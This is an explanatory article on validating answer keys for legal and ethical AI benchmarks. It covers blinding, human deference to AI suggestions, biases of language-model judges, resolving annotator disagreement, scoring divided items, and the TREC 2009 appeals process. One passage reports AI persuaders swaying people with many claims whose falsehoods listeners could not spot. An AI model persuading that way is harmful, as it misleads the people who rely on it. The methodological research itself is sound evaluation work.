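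If agreed items are mixed in, adjudicators could recognize them because A and B would be the same answer. Yes-or-no questions avoid this because the evaluator can always show both options. For an open question like the one about the kettle, the evaluator has to supply a plausible alternative answer, perhaps a wrong one from another model.

The adjudicator's own research can also spoil the fresh judgment. If she asks a chatbot about the kettle, her answer may come from the model under review. The evaluator should supply the legal materials and ban AI tools for this step, including the AI summaries that search engines show above their results. If the answer key is public, the adjudicator must also agree not to look it up.

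### What blinding cannot hide

An adjudicator who uses a chatbot every day may recognise its prose even after an editor has removed the headings and bullet points. The text may still cover every exception, for example, or answer a one-line question at length.

Heavier editing hides more but can damage the answers. *LLM-REVal* (2025) asked people to compare research papers by humans and by language models, with figures, appendices and references removed to conceal authorship. It warns that this may have made some papers seem less complete, especially the human ones. On a legal item, cutting a citation or a "probably" can make a careful answer look careless. The editor should not change an answer's substance or expressed confidence, and a second person should compare both edited answers with the originals.

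To test the blinding, the evaluator can show the adjudicators some pairs again at the end and ask which answer came from the model. Out of 100 guesses, between 40 and 60 would usually be correct by luck. If 80 are correct, the evaluator should check whether the adjudicators favored the answers they took to be the model's. A correct guess doesn't prove that an adjudicator recognized the style, because someone who believes that models know more than annotators will guess that the better answer was the model's, and will often be right.

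### How AI suggestions shift human labels

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured what happens when people see a model's labels before judging for themselves. They preregistered the experiment, recording their plan before collecting data, and gathered over 7,000 annotations from 410 crowd workers. Most of the work concerned 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about health and COVID-19 vaccination. Five people labeled each excerpt with themes from a list of 20, such as mistrust or the influence of family. A control group worked unaided, while other groups saw GPT-4's suggested labels as plain text, as text marked as coming from AI, or already highlighted on the form.

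A theme entered the key if at least three of the five annotators chose it. The overlap between these majority labels and GPT-4's was 40% in the control group and 81% to 87% in the groups that saw suggestions. Schroeder and colleagues then scored GPT-4 against the keys using F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missing and wrongly added labels. GPT-4 averaged 0.47 on the unaided key and 0.79 on the key from annotators who had read its suggestions as plain text. Its labels were the same both times, so the whole improvement came from the change in the key. Llama 3.1's average rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same way.

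An evaluator could easily have mistaken the assisted key for the better one. Annotators with suggestions felt more confident and did no worse on questions testing their understanding of the task. They were also unanimous more often, and the overlap between GPT-4's labels and those that all five annotators chose rose from 8% to as much as 38%. But the content had changed, with the theme of basing vaccine decisions on data appearing four times in the unaided key and 19 times in the assisted one.

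Some of the suggestions may have been good, reminding annotators of themes they had overlooked, but the experiment had no independent standard for checking this. Even a better answer key would be a poor test of GPT-4 if GPT-4 had helped write it.

Like these annotators, who were crowd workers, experts can be swayed by wrong suggestions, though experience helps. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 40 mammograms, 12 of them with a deliberately wrong AI suggestion. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating only 19.8% of the time, down from 79.7%. Very experienced radiologists dropped from 82.3% to 45.5%.

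In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumor cells in images, first alone and two weeks later with AI advice. The advice improved their estimates overall, but in about 7% of cases they changed a correct estimate because of wrong advice. They relied on the advice more under time pressure, which is a reason to pay adjudicators by the hour instead of by the item.

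Closer agreement with a model also doesn't necessarily produce better labels. *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues, 2024) studied professional assessors who grade search results. When the assessors saw a model's grades, their own grades ranked search systems more like the model's did on individual topics. But the overall ranking came no closer to the one from fully manual assessment. This comparison is rough because the two methods covered different topics.

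A newer experiment suggests that AI advice may distort labels most on borderline items. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, had 51 high-school students look for arthritis in 50 knee X-rays and recorded each diagnosis before and after the AI's advice. The AI was trained on labels from the same public collection as the answer key. Judged by that key, the students changed 184 diagnoses from wrong to right after the advice, and 59 from right to wrong.

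Baltay and colleagues also asked a radiologist and two trainees to grade the images without seeing the key or the AI's predictions. These readers graded 23 of the 50 images as indeterminate. Judged by the key, the AI's advice corrected 116 diagnoses on those images and spoiled 26, which accounts for most of its apparent benefit. It corrected 61 and spoiled 40 on the other 27 images, judged by the readers' grades. The readers often disagreed with one another, so their grades aren't clearly correct either. Still, much of the apparent benefit came from the AI steering students toward the key's answer on images that specialists couldn't classify. A legal model that has learned from the same textbooks as the annotators could likewise steer a panel toward the annotators' answers on questions that the law leaves open.

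### Whether to show the model's reasoning

The strict protocol has a drawback, because the model's reasoning may contain something that both the label's author and the adjudicator missed. Suppose the model cites a clause on the second page of the shop's policy, which states that testing an appliance once does not count as use. Anyone can check the clause in a minute. The annotators for *WhoSaidIt* (2026) saw a model's output only after making their own judgments. In several cases the output included a clue they had overlooked, such as the remark "This doesn't look vegetarian!" as a sign that the speaker is vegetarian.

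But a persuasive argument can also change the mind of an adjudicator who was right. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI systems and people try to change the opinions of members of the public on British policy questions. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, who chose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The AI systems still shifted opinions 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale.

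The AI systems' advantage seems to have come from the number of claims they made. An AI system made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims, and listeners mostly couldn't tell when a persuader's claims were false.

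These results may overstate the danger to a panel, because a lawyer with the policy in front of her is in a stronger position than someone chatting about politics. But she won't check 37 claims on every item, so the evaluator can limit each side to perhaps 100 words and require an exact reference for every factual claim. If the label's author left no reasons, another lawyer should write the best case for the label. Otherwise, the adjudicator will see only the case for the model's answer.

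### A verdict before and after the reasons

With these limits in place, the evaluator can ask the adjudicator for two verdicts. She gives the first under the blinded protocol. She then reads both short arguments, still without being told their sources, and gives the second. If she changes her mind, she says what changed it. The table shows some possible results for the kettle.

| First verdict | Second verdict | Her explanation | What it suggests |
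|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Full refund | She had missed the clause on testing. | The label's author probably missed it too. |
| Nothing | Full refund | The argument for a refund is convincing, but she names no new fact or text. | The question is close, or the writing swayed her. |
| Full refund | Nothing | She had missed a later amendment that removed the clause. | The model relied on an outdated policy. |
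| Nothing | Nothing | The clause covers only goods that the shop sold as display models. | The label has survived the best argument against it. |

The second verdict should replace the first only if the adjudicator names a specific point and a colleague who hasn't read the arguments confirms it. Otherwise the first verdict stands, and the evaluator publishes the change beside it.

Across a whole benchmark, the difference between the two stages measures how far the reasons moved the panel, but not whether they moved it in the right direction. To check this, the evaluator can include legal items with settled answers and attach both a sound argument for the right side and a well-written one for the wrong side. If reading the arguments changes six verdicts on these items from wrong to right and five from right to wrong, the second stage has barely improved accuracy. Few moral items have settled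 answers, so for moral questions the difference shows only how much the reasons influenced the panel.

When the verdict is a number, such as a score for an essay on legal ethics, Rosbach and colleagues describe a standard measure called the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final score − first score) / (advised score − first score)

An adjudicator who starts at 4 out of 10, reads an argument for 8 and ends at 6 has moved half the way to the advice, which is a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it completely. Rosbach and colleagues cite an average of 0.54 for family doctors who received AI assessments of cancer risk. A high weight is fine if the advice is good, so the evaluator should compare the weights for sound and unsound arguments on the planted items.

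### Language models as adjudicators

A language model can adjudicate thousands of items for less than a panel charges for a few dozen, but it needs blinding as much as people do. Duricic (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, found that showing models a wrong earlier label blocked 48% of the corrections they would otherwise have made and flipped about 10% of their correct judgments. Telling them to disregard the label did not reliably prevent this. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) describes a test in which models compared two summaries from the same language model, one of them falsely marked as coming from an older kind of system. The source labels alone shifted the models' verdicts.

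The order of the answers can also change the verdict. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had models from four families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) compare pairs of answers. Swapping the order changed the winner in 55% of the comparisons. An evaluator should therefore present every pair in both orders and record no verdict if the winner changes.

Blinding works less well against a model's preference for text like its own. Awuni and colleagues compared how much support judges from different model families gave the same answers. Judges gave answers from their own family 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support than other judges did, although no model judged its own output. Text from a model's own family was also more predictable to it, with each word or word fragment assigned about twice the probability on average. Accounting for this predictability reduced the measured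 preference by 61%. That doesn't prove that familiarity causes the preference, but if it does, removing names won't help, because the model is responding to the wording.

Detailed rubrics only partly reduce the problem. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that one small Gemma model overrated its own HealthBench answers by nearly 11 points, while Llama models showed no strong self-preference. The bias was lower on easily verified criteria, such as whether a reply followed an instruction. Elaborate writing can also mislead a judge. Li and colleagues found that the commercial judge JEV scored 13.5 points below GPT-6 on pairs where the wrong answer was more elaborate.

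Adding more model judges helps less than their number suggests. If *k* judges have an average correlation of *r* between their errors, their votes are worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

independent votes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the average correlation was 0.39, so nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when independent errors would have produced less than one such item. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) puts the value of ten judges at about 3.5 and finds that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed does not eliminate the shared errors.

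Using one model to judge another's answer becomes circular on normative questions. Two models trained on similar text and tuned toward similar ideas of good behaviour will tend to give similar weight to a promise or a risk. If one endorses the other's answer, the evaluator has learned little more than that the models are similar. The process is even more circular when a model rewrites the rubric that will be used to score it or a closely related model.

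### Escalation in the "Protection Mode" study

*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows a way to use model adjudicators on moral material. The researchers gave nine models 285 scenarios like one in which a healthy Labrador is standing in five centimetres of water when an e-book reader falls in beside it. The model must choose whether to lead the dog out first or rescue the device. Many models often chose the dog, even though it was in little danger and the device was getting wetter. The researchers call this pattern Protection Mode. Four human raters chose the object every time.

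The models answered in free text, so two other fairly small models, from Mistral and Google, labeled which action each of 42,180 replies put first, without being told which model had written it. They agreed on 39,446 replies, or 93.5%, and the researchers accepted those labels. A larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, reviewed the other 2,734 without seeing the earlier labels. GPT-5.6 Sol then reviewed 462 replies that remained unresolved, and people reviewed another 23.

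Escalation limited human review to a handful of replies, but it left the labels that the models agreed on nearly unchecked. The researchers compared 100 random final labels with a human reviewer's and found no errors. The true error rate could still be as high as about 3%. Only six or seven of the 100 would have come from replies on which the first two models disagreed, so the check is also weak evidence about the hard cases.

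The design is defensible mainly because the judges were told to identify the chosen action and not to consider which action was better. Someone who thinks the dog should always come first can still agree that a reply put the e-book reader first. If the researchers had asked which choice was right, the judges' own values would have entered the key. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, was one of the nine models under test, and at its lowest thinking setting it put the person or animal first in 31% of its replies. If it had been judging which choice was right, its judgments would have reflected the tendency that the study was measuring. Instead, it settled only which action was chosen, and only in replies from Qwen models.

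Using a model as adjudicator is defensible for questions it can answer from the text or a clear rule, such as whether a reply cites the right deadline. The model should come from a different family than the system under review and should first match human experts on a sample of the same kind of item. The evaluator should send people every item on which model judges disagree or change their verdicts, along with a random sample of those on which the models agree. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) supports using disagreement to select items for human review, since agreement between experts fell from 93% to 60% on texts that divided the models.

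If the shop's policy has a clause on testing appliances, a model can find and quote it. If it has no such clause and the question is whether keeping the customer's money would be fair, the model can write one of the short arguments, but people should give the verdict.

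## Telling a mistaken label from a reasonable disagreement

Even a careful, blinded panel will split on some items. The evaluator can't tell from a three-to-two vote whether two people misread the statute or all five understood it and weighed it differently, so they have to test the reasons behind the votes. Any mistake needs correcting. A disagreement that remains among competent, informed judges who have made no mistake is reasonable, and the item needs another way of scoring.

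### Five tests

The quickest test is to show an annotator the text or rule that her answer seems to overlook and ask whether she stands by it. If she says "I missed that", she made a mistake. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel and colleagues, 2024) uses a version of this test on the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Four annotators gave labels with explanations and later judged whether the explanations, including their own, supported the labels. A label counts as an error if nobody who chose it approves their own explanation on review. This catches lapses of attention, but a lawyer who misunderstands a term will probably still approve an explanation based on that misunderstanding. On legal items the evaluator should therefore show the annotator the rule as well as her own reasoning.

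People may also retract because they feel outnumbered. Van Dijck, Aguilera and Chakravarthy (2024), in *Deciphering disagreement in the annotation of EU legislation*, reduced this pressure by telling three law students where their labels conflicted but not what the others had answered. The students were marking obligations, prohibitions, powers and other elements in 200 provisions. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement on prohibitions rose from 0.49 to 0.71 after the students looked again, while agreement on powers rose only from 0.25 to 0.35. Two of the students had overlooked some prohibitions and found them the second time. Looking again helped less with deciding whether "Member States shall establish a legal and administrative framework" imposes an obligation or confers a power. Each student marked only about a dozen prohibitions, so the figures are rough.

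An annotator who changes an answer may still consider the first one reasonable. When the same students labeled 20 of the provisions again, one of them agreed with her own earlier labels for "if-then" rules no better than chance (−0.08), although she had agreed well with her two colleagues on the full set (0.71 and 0.79). Van Dijck and colleagues conclude that the students found more than one answer justified. Tiredness could also explain the change, but either way the evaluator should ask why the annotator's answer changed before calling the first one a mistake.

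The next test is to have the people who disagree discuss the question. If the disagreement ends because someone points to a clause, one side had probably made a mistake. If it ends without a new reason, someone may simply have given in. A disagreement that continues after discussion may still come from a mistake, because people can be stubborn.

A new panel can show whether the split recurs. Suppose an item has a right answer and each judge misses it 10% of the time, independently. A new panel of five will then split three to two only about 8% of the time. If opinion among competent judges really divides 60 to 40, that split will happen 58% of the time. With ten new judges, the chance of at least three on each side is 7% if the item has a right answer and 82% if opinion is divided. The evaluator should leave out the original panel's votes, since she chose to retest the item because they were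 split. She also still has to read the judges' reasons, because both panels can miss the same thing, such as a definition deep in a long document.

Another test is whether the two sides disagree about facts or values. If one side thinks a patient refused treatment and the other thinks he agreed, the medical record can settle the dispute, but it can't help if they agree on the facts and weigh them differently. Many disputes involve both facts and values. For example, people who favour telling a patient the truth may also believe that doing so causes less harm. In these cases, the evaluator should settle the factual part and then ask everyone again.

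Finally, a clearer question might remove the disagreement. Van Dijck and colleagues asked their students to mark references to documents that "can be considered 'law'", and one student included international technical standards while another did not. A sentence in the instructions saying whether such standards count would have settled it. *Judgment Sieve* (2023) describes a procedure in which groups discuss a contested case to write a guideline for similar ones. This saves work when the same ambiguity recurs throughout a benchmark.

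A rewrite can also remove disagreement by answering the question. Adding "Assume that honesty matters more than kindness" to an item would settle many moral disputes, but the item would no longer test moral judgment. The evaluator may add a definition or a fact, such as a date or place, from the label's source, but not a ranking of values that the source doesn't contain.

### A decision sequence

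The tests work best in an order that rules out cheap explanations before anyone pays for a new panel.

1. **Complete the question.** Ask the panel members how they read it. If a missing detail explains the split, add the detail and put the new question to both the panel and the model. If nobody can supply the detail, remove the item as defective.
2. **Check the facts and rules.** Have each side list what its answer depends on, and check the list. Show the results to anyone whose reasons fail and ask for a new answer. If the panel now agrees, the rejected answer was a mistake.
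3. **Exchange reasons.** Circulate them unsigned and vote again. Count a change of mind only if the person can name what caused it. If everyone now agrees, that answer becomes the label.
4. **Ask a fresh panel.** Its five members should know nothing about the earlier votes, the label or the model's answer. If at least two people choose each of two answers, for reasons that pass the check in step 2, record the item as divided and list those answers as acceptable. If four or five agree, use their answer as the label and publish the dissent.

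The cutoff in step 4 is a convention. If opinion is really split 60 to 40, at least four of five judges will still agree 42% of the time, so an important item should have ten judges.

Here are three invented items on which a panel has split three to two in favour of the label.

A staff handbook pays overtime for hours worked beyond 40 a week. Asha works 36 hours and takes eight hours of paid leave. Is she owed overtime? The label is yes and the model's answer is no. All five reviewers interpret the question the same way, so the evaluator moves to step 2. The three who said yes had added 36 and 8. The other two cite the rule on the next page that paid leave does not count as hours worked. The three read it and withdraw their answer, so the label is wrong.

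A charity's policy bars trustees from voting on contracts with relatives. Omar stays in the room while the board considers his sister's bid, but he doesn't vote. The question is "Did he do anything wrong?" The label is no, and the model's answer is yes. In step 1, the evaluator finds that three people took "wrong" to mean "against the policy" and two took it to mean "unethical". The label is based on the policy, so the evaluator changes the question to "Did he break the charity's policy?" All five now answer no. The evaluator also gives the model the new question and doesn't count its answer to the old one as an error.

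Lena is writing a reference for a former employee who was often late while he nursed his dying mother. The form asks about punctuality. May she leave that line blank? The label is no, and the model's answer is yes. A panel of five agrees on the facts but splits on the answer. Three think the new employer is entitled to an honest answer, and two think it would be unfair for him to lose the job because of those months. Nobody changes sides after reading the other side's reasons, and a fresh panel splits three to two in favour of yes. This is a reasonable disagreement, so both answers are acceptable. If the model had advised Lena to write that he was always on time, that answer would still be wrong, because nobody on either panel defended lying.

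### How much legal disagreement is error

*Inconsistent Assessment of Responsiveness in E-Discovery* (Grossman and Cormack, 2011) tested whether inconsistent decisions in legal document review come from human error or differences of opinion. In US lawsuits, each side must hand over the documents that fall within the other side's request. The data came from a 2009 research exercise with seven mock requests. Law students and contract attorneys judged the documents first, and participating teams could appeal those decisions to the Topic Authority, the senior lawyer who had defined what the request covered.

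Grossman and Cormack reviewed 623 documents on which the Topic Authority had overturned the first decision. They chose 50 at random from each combination of request and outcome, or took all of them where there were fewer than 50. One of the two read each document and classified it as clearly within the request, clearly outside it, or arguable, meaning that informed, reasonable people might differ.

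They agreed with the Topic Authority that the answer was clear on nearly 90% of the documents, thought the Topic Authority was clearly wrong on about 5%, and found only about 5% arguable, though they had expected most to be arguable. In one clear case, a reviewer had rejected an email whose author planned to be "shredding 'till 11am", although the request asked for documents about shredding. An arguable case was a message that mentioned "manly Monday night Football" in passing, under a request about fantasy football and football gambling.

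The main objection is that the definition of relevance came from the people whose decisions were under review. Each Topic Authority had written guidelines for the request, and Grossman and Cormack judged by those guidelines. Grossman had been the Topic Authority for the shredding request. Two lawyers might define a request differently, and this study would not detect the difference. Grossman and Cormack acknowledge that they are not independent of the exercise. They show that most of these disagreements disappear once somebody has set the definition, which is useful if the label is supposed to record that person's decision.

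The choice of documents may also have favoured clear errors, because a team has most reason to appeal when it thinks a decision is plainly wrong, and the study left out appeals that the Topic Authority rejected. Grossman and Cormack argue instead that the selection concentrated on controversial documents. A small follow-up suggests that the Topic Authority's own view was not fixed. Without seeing the earlier decisions, Grossman re-judged ten documents on which Cormack had disagreed with her or found the answer arguable. She repeated her decision on five, reversed it on three and called two arguable.

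In *Mining Legal Arguments to Study Judicial Formalism*, Koref, Held and colleagues (2025) studied how trained law students marked eight types of argument in 272 decisions of the two Czech supreme courts. They judged most of the students' disagreements to be reasonable, with good reasons for either label, and found that clear mistakes were rare. Better definitions, more examples and flowcharts helped only modestly with the three hardest types. Koref and colleagues don't report how many disagreements they put in each group, and they were judging annotators they had trained themselves.

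The agreement scores are better evidence. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the students' scores were about 0.95 for arguments from earlier cases and about 0.2 for arguments from practical consequences. Carelessness can't easily explain such a large gap between two labels applied by the same students. A citation of an earlier case is easy to recognise, but a court that mentions a consequence may or may not be relying on it. The share of disagreement that is error therefore depends heavily on the concept, and the figure for emails about shredding shouldn't be applied to judgments about reasonable care.

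The French study of implicit citations falls between these two. Floro and colleagues published the third expert's reasons for deciding the 339 pairs on which the first two had disagreed:

| The third expert's decision | Disputed pairs |
|---|---|
| No: the passage only states facts or a party's claims | 147 (43%) |
| No: a special set of rules applies instead | 61 (18%) |
| No: other reasons | 106 (31%) |
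| Yes: the court applied the article | 25 (7%) |

The disagreements also ran mostly in one direction, with the first annotator saying no and the second saying yes in 256 of the 339 pairs. Random slips would have been more evenly split, so the two probably had different ideas of how much reasoning a passage must contain before it "applies" an article. Clearer instructions might have prevented many of these disagreements.

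Some of the disagreements over special rules were probably mistakes about the law. In one case, a court held that a copy of a loan offer was only "a beginning of proof in writing", a phrase from the Civil Code. The second annotator said the court had applied the Code. The first disagreed because consumer credit has its own rules of proof, and the third expert sided with the first. Under the protocol, disagreements went straight to the third expert, so nobody learned whether the second annotator would have retracted the label. Floro and colleagues say their results are consistent with real ambiguity but don't prove it.

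Models did worse on the disputed pairs. Where the final label was no, the best system wrongly labeled 14.3% of the disputed pairs yes, compared with 8.4% of the agreed ones. It was also overconfident, with an average gap between confidence and accuracy about twice as large on disputed pairs (0.30) as on agreed ones (0.15). In the loan case, it gave the wrong answer with a confidence of 0.87. An evaluator therefore can't rely on a model's confidence to identify items that are open to disagreement.

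These rates come from a deliberately difficult sample, because an AI model had already classified every pair as containing an implicit citation. The first two annotators agreed on 98 of 100 pairs that the model had rejected.

Much of the disagreement between experts can come from an incomplete question. In *From Dissonance to Insights*, Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2023) asked two specialists to predict the outcomes of European human rights cases and highlight the facts that supported their predictions. Across 76 pairs of a case and an article of the European Convention on Human Rights, the specialists' agreement on which words to highlight averaged a kappa of only 0.24. Xu and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to missing information about what the applicant had alleged. For example, the court's database often listed only the main complaint, and the task didn't separate the several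 parts of the right to a fair trial.

In two groups of cases with such problems, average agreement was 0.09 and 0.15, compared with 0.28 and 0.26 in the remaining cases. The missing information clearly mattered, but agreement was still low without those problems. The measure compares individual words, and one specialist highlighted about 30% more words than the other, which may explain some of the remaining disagreement.

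The specialists also agreed more closely on cases that had divided the judges (0.34) than on unanimous ones (0.22). Xu and colleagues suggest that the law on the issues that divided the judges may have settled since. If so, an evaluator should record when she found opinion on an item divided, as she does for a legal label.

Most published legal datasets lack the information needed to repeat this kind of analysis. Braun's survey of 29 publications found that every dataset had removed all trace of disagreement. According to van Dijck and colleagues, the average kappa among those that reported one was 0.76, and they often described the annotation only by stating that a legal expert had done it. Without the original answers and reasons, an evaluator can't ask anyone to retract an answer and has to start again with a new panel. Koref and colleagues avoid this problem by publishing every annotator's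 labels alongside the final ones.

Someone who corrects labels can erase reasonable disagreement without meaning to. Van Dijck and colleagues had a member of their team correct only the labels that broke the guidelines, hoping that any remaining differences would be reasonable disagreements. After the corrections, agreement rose to 0.98 on prohibitions and from 0.35 to 0.64 on powers. They concluded that the team member had probably applied his own reading of the guidelines. Anyone correcting labels should therefore have to cite the text that makes each one an error.

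### Scoring items that stay divided

Once the evaluator has recorded that experts disagree on some items, she can drop those items, accept any defensible answer, compare the model's answers with the distribution of expert answers, or report a lower and an upper score. Her choice can change which model ranks first.

An invented benchmark has ten items, each answered by ten experts. The experts agree on seven items and disagree on three: Lena's reference, whether a student may hand in an essay he wrote for another course, and what an employer should do with a bookkeeper who hid a small mistake. The evaluator asks two models each question ten times. Model A gives the same answer to a question every time, while Model B's answers vary on the three disputed items.

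| Item | Experts | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven settled items | Unanimous | 6 right | 5 right |
| Reference | 60% yes, 40% no | Yes | 70% yes, 30% no |
| Essay | 30% yes, 70% no | Yes | 30% yes, 70% no |
| Bookkeeper | 50% warn, 50% dismiss | Do nothing | 60% warn, 40% dismiss |

Let *N* be the number of items, *D* the number of divided items and *c* the number of settled items that the model gets right. Let *a* be the number of divided items on which the model's most frequent answer is one the panel accepted. For Model A, *a* is 2, because its most frequent answer about the bookkeeper is to do nothing, which no expert would do. For Model B, *a* is 3.

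To compare a model with the experts on a divided item, let *p* be the share of experts who give an answer and *q* the share of the model's runs that give it. The item's score is

s = 1 − ½ × (sum of |p − q| over all possible answers)

The score is 1 if the shares match exactly and 0 if they don't overlap. Model A scores 0.6 on the reference, 0.3 on the essay and 0 on the bookkeeper, for a total of 0.9. Model B scores 0.9, 1 and 0.9, for a total of 2.8.

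| Scoring rule | Formula | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop divided items | c / (N − D) | 6/7 = 86% | 5/7 = 71% |
| Accept any defensible answer | (c + a) / N | 8/10 = 80% | 8/10 = 80% |
| Match the expert distribution | (c + sum of s) / N | 6.9/10 = 69% | 7.8/10 = 78% |
| Lower and upper score | c/N to (c + a)/N | 60% to 80% | 50% to 80% |

Model A wins by about 14 points (one item in seven) under the first rule, ties under the second and loses by nine points under the third. A developer who picked the rule after seeing the answers could therefore decide which model wins.

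Dropping divided items is easy to explain, but it hides Model A's bad answer about the bookkeeper. The FDA similarly warns evaluators of medical tests against discarding equivocal results, which are neither positive nor negative, because doing so will probably bias the estimate of the test's performance. One option it suggests is to report two sets of figures, one counting the equivocal results as positive and the other as negative.

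The FDA's rule covers unclear results from the test being evaluated, which would correspond to unclear answers from the model. On a divided item, the answer key is unclear instead. The reason for the rule still applies, because leaving out hard cases makes a system look better than it is. In the French study, dropping the disputed pairs would cut the best system's false positive rate from 11.7% to 8.4%. An evaluator who drops items should at least report how many and how the model answered them.

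Accepting any defensible answer works well when most possible answers are bad. On a yes-or-no item that divides the panel, both answers are acceptable, so even a coin flip gets full marks. If a benchmark has many such items, this rule will make every model look good.

Matching the distribution makes sense when labels are meant to record how opinion divides, and court votes are one source of such labels. *Through the Lens of Split Vote* (Xu, Santosh and colleagues, 2024) collected the votes of judges at the European Court of Human Rights on 17,604 pairs of a case and an article. About 7% of the votes were split, and around 60% of the split votes in the seven-judge Chambers had a single dissenter. Models' probabilities for each outcome matched the judges' votes only to a limited extent.

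The method needs a lot of experts. If three out of five say yes, the true share among all such experts could be from about 15% to 95%. Even if 30 out of 50 say yes, it could be from 45% to 74%. A model that varies its answers as the experts do may also be a poor adviser, since two clients with identical cases could get different advice. Asking the model to estimate what share of experts would say yes avoids this, because it can give the same estimate every time.

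For legal and ethical benchmarks, the best headline results are probably the lower and upper scores, with the score on settled items beside them. The lower score gives no credit for divided items, and the upper score gives credit for every defensible answer. A reader who agrees with Dworkin that hard cases have right answers can take the model's true score to lie between the two, provided the panel's accepted answers include the right one. A reader who thinks both answers to a divided item are fine can use the upper score.

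Overlapping ranges make two models look harder to compare than they are. From the ranges alone, Model A could be anywhere from 20 points behind Model B to 30 points ahead. But each model's most frequent answer about the reference is yes, so that item doesn't affect the difference between them. Their most frequent answers about the essay differ, so only one can be right. Model A's answer about the bookkeeper is wrong whatever the right answer is, while Model B's may be right. Model A is one item ahead on the settled questions, so overall it is between 10 points behind and 20 points ahead. Evaluators comparing models should work out this difference item by item.

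### Testing the items the model got right

A developer could try to excuse any error by calling it a reasonable disagreement. The decision sequence limits this by requiring at least two people on a fresh panel to reach the model's answer without having seen it. The model's argument doesn't count toward the two, however persuasive it is.

The evaluator also has to apply the same tests to items on which the model matched the label, because an item too uncertain to count against the model can't count as a clear success either. Looking for reasonable disagreement only in items on which the model and the label differ would repeat the mistake of discrepant resolution.

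Suppose a model matches 800 of 1,000 labels, and a panel finds that 60 of the 200 disputed items are divided and the model is wrong on the other 140. If the evaluator reviews nothing further, she will report a score between 80% and 86%, depending on how she counts the divided items, or 85.1% if she drops them (800 of 940).

She then has the panel judge a random 200 of the 800 agreed items, mixed in with the disputed ones. Any item that splits the panel goes through the same sequence, and 20 are found to be divided. That is 10% of the sample, so she estimates that 80 of the 800 agreed items are divided. Assuming the other labels are right, the model has 720 clear successes. Its score now ranges from 72% to 86%, and is 83.7% (720 of 860) without the divided items. The lower end has a margin of error of about three points because it is estimated from a sample.

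Divided items will usually be more common among the model's errors, as they were among the French system's false positives. But if the panel finds 60 divided items among the disputed ones and none in a large sample of agreed ones, the evaluator should check whether the blinding failed. The panel may have worked out which answers were the model's and looked harder for reasons to excuse them.

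## Allowing appeals against labels

In the procedures described so far, the evaluator chooses which labels a panel will check. An appeals process leaves much of that choice to developers. The evaluator shows them the labels and their scores, they object to labels they think are wrong, and someone with authority rules on each objection. Developers will probably study the items on which they lost points more closely than a hired reviewer would, and at their own expense, but they have no reason to look for mistakes that raised their scores.

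### The 2009 Legal Track

At the yearly Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), teams test search methods on shared material. Its 2009 Legal Track imitated the document search in a US lawsuit and produced the overturned decisions that Grossman and Cormack later reviewed. Eleven teams, eight of them companies, searched 569,034 email messages from the energy company Enron for anything covered by seven invented requests. Before submitting its results on a request, each team could question that request's Topic Authority for up to ten hours.

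Hedin, Tomlinson and colleagues (2009), in *Overview of the TREC 2009 Legal Track*, describe how the organisers then built the answer key:

1. They sorted the messages by which teams had submitted them as relevant. Four submissions make 16 groups, from messages that every team chose to messages that none did. The organisers drew a random sample from each group, about 7,000 documents per request.
2. Law students, other volunteers and professional reviewers labeled each sampled document "responsive" (within the request) or "non-responsive".
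3. Each team received all the labels for its requests, along with its provisional scores. It could appeal any label but had to explain in writing why the label was wrong.
4. The Topic Authority ruled on every appeal, with no second round. Any label that nobody appealed stayed in the key.

Grossman and Cormack counted the results:

| First-pass label | Labels | Appealed | Reversed | Share of appeals that succeeded | Share of all labels reversed |
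|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsive | 5,386 | 1,658 | 1,552 | 94% | 29% |
| Non-responsive | 41,913 | 1,312 | 1,100 | 84% | 3% |

The rulings removed 1,552 documents from the responsive list and added 1,100. The list became only 8% shorter, but more than a fifth of the documents on the final list were new.

### How far the scores moved

Hedin and colleagues report only the scores after the appeals, but the earlier ones can be calculated from their sampling tables. The track's main score was F1, which falls when a team misses relevant messages or submits irrelevant ones. The table covers two requests, one about prepay transactions (a type of commodity deal) and one about shredding and other handling of evidence. For each team, the third column shows how many of its disagreements with the first-pass labels it appealed.

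| Request | Team | Disagreements appealed | F1 before | F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepay transactions | University of Waterloo | 95% | 0.07 | 0.84 |
| Prepay transactions | Cleary Gottlieb and Backstop | 22% | 0.02 | 0.32 |
| Prepay transactions | Clearwell Systems | 17% | 0.11 | 0.30 |
| Prepay transactions | University of Pittsburgh | 0% | 0.03 | 0.14 |
| Shredding | H5 | 98% | 0.17 | 0.80 |
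| Shredding | Cleary Gottlieb and Backstop | 26% | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| Shredding | Applied Discovery | 0% | 0.07 | 0.12 |

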